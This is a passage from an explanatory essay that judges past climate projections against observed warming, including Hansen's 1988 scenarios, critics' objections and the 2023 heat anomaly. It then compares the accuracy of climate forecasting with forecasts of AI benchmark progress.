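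On the rate of warming alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

The second way of scoring allows for errors in the projected forcing. Suppose a modeller projects warming of 0.30°C per decade because forcing will rise by 0.60 watts per square metre per decade. Forcing actually rises by 0.40 watts, and the planet warms by 0.20°C. The projection was 50% too warm, but the response per watt was right:

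0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5°C per watt per square metre

Hausfather and colleagues multiplied this ratio by 3.7 watts, their figure for the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They call the result, here 1.85°C, the implied transient climate response. It is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans are still absorbing heat while the forcing rises.

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Five of the seven that had failed now passed, and one that had passed, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, now failed. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell had predicted the temperature accurately because he overestimated the planet's response and underestimated the forcing. Oreskes and her co-authors had warned that a wrong model could make an accurate prediction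 in this way.

The study also gives each projection a skill score, which compares it with a guess that the temperature won't change. For a single trend, the score is roughly

skill = 1 − (size of the error ÷ size of the actual change)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than a guess of no change scores 0.

| Projection | Skill on temperature trend | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
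| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen's group, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average, including the 2007 projection | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is the same in both columns, so the adjustment raised the number of passes without making the typical projection more accurate. Some projections probably passed more easily because the actual forcing is uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, which widens the range that counts as consistent. For example, the skill range for Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection is 0.57 to 0.99 on temperature but −0.11 to 0.94 after the adjustment. The test that 14 projections passed was therefore looser than the one that 10 passed.

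The 17 projections are also far from independent. Five come from two papers by Hansen's group. According to the economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of the study, Manabe and Mitchell both used a climate sensitivity of 2.3°C in their early projections, and three other early projections used 2.4°C.

Even so, the early projections are impressive because there was no warming trend in past temperatures to extend. Hausfather and colleagues point out that scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for some decades. The forecast of warming came from physics, and a curve fitted to recent temperatures would have predicted cooling.

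### Hansen's 1988 projection

Hansen's group published a climate projection with three scenarios in 1988, and the projection featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions and Scenario C drastic cuts. The group called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than occurred. Its forcing rose 27% too fast, mostly because the group expected more methane and more halocarbons, the industrial gases that include CFCs. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so by this rough calculation the model's warming per watt of forcing was about 21% too high. Part of that gap arises because the model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, while the observed record uses water temperature over the oceans, which makes its trend about 7% lower. Hausfather and colleagues found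 the remaining difference small enough for the model's response to be consistent with observations.

The adjustment doesn't work for Scenario C, whose forcing hardly changed after 2000. A planet keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off, so dividing that warming by the small change in forcing makes the response look too strong.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected in a comment under Schmidt's post that the 1988 forecasts "ran hot". He didn't blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, which he thinks nobody can do. He had also argued in 2008 that the 1988 projection and the successive IPCC ones couldn't all be right, since they differed from one another. They can all be consistent with observations if the margin of error is wide enough, but that is a weaker claim than being right. Pielke's complaint matters for anyone who relied on the forecast as published. Scenario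 B would have misled a city planning its sea defences in 1988, whatever the reason for the error. The adjusted score instead tests whether the model responded to greenhouse gases about as strongly as the Earth does, and on that the model came fairly close.

The overshoot looks smaller with more years of data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives an observed trend of 0.23°C per decade since 1984. Scenario B's trend of 0.29°C per decade is 26% too high. Some of the improvement may come from the earlier starting date, and some from the exceptional warmth since 2023.

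### McKitrick's objections

McKitrick argues that natural events made the models look more accurate than they were. Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet near the start of the test period, which made the later rise look steeper. When he removed the estimated effects of eruptions and El Niño from one temperature record, the trend since 1988 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. By his tests, Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C per decade was compatible with the original trend but not with the adjusted one.

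Removing Pinatubo from the observations alone makes the comparison with Scenarios B and C uneven because, according to Hausfather and colleagues, both scenarios included eruptions of their own. The correction would be sensible for a projection without eruptions. It also made little difference to trends that started after 1995.

His other main objection is to the adjustment for forcing. By his tests, temperature fluctuates around a steady trend, while forcing drifts upwards without returning to one. Relating two such series directly can make results look far more precise than they are, so he repeated the calculation for the projections since 1988, mostly using year-to-year changes. He too found no significant difference between models and observations, but his ranges were so wide that they included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the records are too short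 to test the models' response.

He is right that the adjusted scores deserve wider margins, but his method goes too far the other way, and he acknowledges that it discards a lot of information. The planet warms by about 0.02°C in a typical year, while the weather and El Niño often move the annual temperature by 0.1°C or more. The warming is therefore almost impossible to see in any single year's change, but easy to see after 30 years, when it adds up to 0.6°C. Physics also gives a reason to relate temperature to forcing, which a purely statistical test ignores. The unadjusted result, 10 out of 17, doesn't depend on that regression.

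McKitrick's argument that some models were right for the wrong reasons is stronger. The climate researcher Nic Lewis supports it in a note added to the article. The early models counted only carbon dioxide, but total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that left out the other causes and still matched the warming must have responded too strongly. Hausfather and colleagues also found that five of the 1970s projections had responses at the high end of the observed range, probably because their makers assumed that the oceans would not delay warming. The criticism doesn't fit the IPCC's 1990 projection, which overestimated the growth in forcing by 55% but came much closer on the response.

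### The heat of 2023

Climate scientists also forecast the global temperature a year ahead. This should be much easier than projecting several decades, because they know the long-term trend and whether an El Niño is likely. *2023's unexpected and unexplained warming* (Hausfather, 2024) reports that the UK Met Office, NASA's Schmidt, Berkeley Earth and the climate website Carbon Brief each published a forecast for 2023 before the year's data came out. None of them expected an exceptional year. NASA reports that Schmidt's statistical model had been right every year since 2016, but it underestimated 2023, as did the methods of Hausfather and others. ScienceAlert quotes Schmidt as writing in *Nature* that "no year has confounded climate scientists' predictive capabilities more".

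By late 2025, researchers had explained part of the excess. The table's estimates come from *What are the causes of recent record-high global temperatures?* (Hausfather, 2025). The expected level is the long-term trend, including some acceleration.

| Influence | 2023 (°C) | 2024 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Less sulphur pollution from ships and other sources | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| A strong solar cycle | 0.04 | 0.07 |
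| Hunga Tonga eruption | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Actual excess over the expected level | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The known causes account for nearly all of the excess in 2024 but less than half of it in 2023. Ordinary variability could explain the remaining 0.10°C, since the El Niño estimate alone has a margin of error of ±0.13°C. How unusual 2023 looks also depends on the assumed trend. An excess like that year's would occur once in 25 years by Hausfather's method, but the *Indicators of Global Climate Change* reports, which put human-caused warming higher, estimated once in four years.

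The El Niño figure for 2023 may be too low. Hausfather calculated it from the usual relationship between the tropical Pacific in February and March and the whole year's global temperature. But in 2023 the heat arrived about four months before El Niño peaked, which had not happened with any earlier El Niño in the modern record. Mex, Cassou and colleagues (2026), in *Physical understanding of the extreme global temperature jump in 2023*, trace this early heat to the three preceding years of La Niña, El Niño's cool counterpart. The eastern Pacific had been unusually cold, so its surface warmed steeply when El Niño began. This warming thinned the low clouds there and let in more sunlight. The western Pacific stayed warm and rainy instead of becoming drier as usual, and the rain released heat into the atmosphere months earlier than normal.

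They conclude that El Niño caused most of the jump from 2022 to 2023. The mechanism is plausible and observations support each step, but they worked it out after the event. A better test would be to forecast the next El Niño that follows a long La Niña. Their account also covers only a one-year change, whereas low cloud has been declining for about a decade. Hausfather lists natural variability, cleaner air and warming itself as possible causes of that decline. If warming is thinning the clouds, climate sensitivity may be towards the upper end of current estimates, and the 2023 miss would have been an early sign of a larger error in the long-range projections.

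Trends over the past 15 years don't settle the matter. Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (The Climate Brink, 2025) compares three generations of models. Those run in about 2004 closely match the warming since 1970 but have warmed too slowly since the early 2000s. The newest, run in about 2020, warm roughly 23% too fast since 1970 but do better on the last two decades. Most of the period since 1970 had already happened when modellers ran them, so only the recent years are a forecast. The world has warmed at about 0.4°C per decade since 2011, but that period began with a strong La Niña and ended soon after an El Niño. Between 1998 and 2012, the models seemed to warm too fast.

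November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than pre-industrial times in the European Copernicus data, the first month above 2°C. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University checked when 45 models from about seven years earlier had projected such a month, and the midpoint of their dates was 2034, according to WSOC-TV's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal*. Unlike in 2023, the extra heat had an obvious cause. In *The first month above 2C* (2026), Hausfather puts the long-term trend at 1.48°C and attributes the rest to what may become the strongest El Niño on record. Climate models produce El Niños but don't predict their dates, so one early month is weak evidence against the models. Other temperature datasets may put the month below 2°C, since they have recently differed by as much as 0.1°C.

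### One AI model, or the whole field

A model ladder gives a conditional forecast of one specified training run. Governments, investors and the public more often want an unconditional forecast of what the best system anywhere will be able to do by a certain date.

An early test of such forecasts began in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores that any system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

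| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasts were close on video, too high on altered images and far too low on mathematics. The mathematics record came from Minerva, which Google announced at the end of the contest period. Google had trained a language model further on scientific and mathematical text, then taken the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. A forecaster who knew exactly how larger models would perform with 2021 methods could still have missed the result.

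The MATH forecast has a skill score of 0.13, compared with an average of 0.69 for the climate projections. The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%, and the forecast captured only about 6 of the 43 points of progress that followed. All five forecasts for Uslu and colleagues' particle-physics models score at least 0.90, if we take the best loss among the small runs as the guess of no change. The comparison is rough, but skill was higher where forecasters had to guess less. The physicists set every input themselves, while the climate modellers had to guess future emissions and the contest forecasters had to guess what researchers would invent.

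In a more recent case, AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the institute attaches a caveat about the problem sets and scores on different sets aren't strictly comparable. This is also only one benchmark, and judging whether experts usually underestimate progress would require scoring all their forecasts, including those on robots, medicine and the economy, where progress may have been slower than they expected.

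No model ladder could have supplied the missing forecast, because a ladder takes the recipe, the budget and the date as given. Suppose a developer's ladder predicts, without error, a score of 20% at today's largest budget and 35% at ten times that budget. Suppose also that a better recipe, if somebody finds one in time, is worth another tenfold increase in compute and would raise the second score to 50%. The best score next year could then be anything from 20 to 50%:

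| | Today's recipe | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Today's budget | 20% | 35% |
| Ten times the budget | 35% | 50% |

To choose among these cases, the forecaster has to judge how much companies will spend, what they will discover and when they will release it. More small runs might help find the better recipe, but they can't show whether a competitor has already found it. The ladder's figures are uncertain too, since Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance followed a predictable trend with loss on only 39% of the tasks they examined.

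Hausfather and colleagues could separate Hansen's error about emissions from his error about the climate because forcing puts greenhouse gases, aerosols and the sun on a common scale. AI has no comparable measure. Training compute captures only part of what changes, because a better method can raise scores sharply with little extra compute, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did. When experts forecast 14% and the result is 33%, nobody can calculate how much of the error came from the size of the training runs and how much from better methods. Forecasters could make part of that calculation possible by recording the compute they expect alongside each predicted score.
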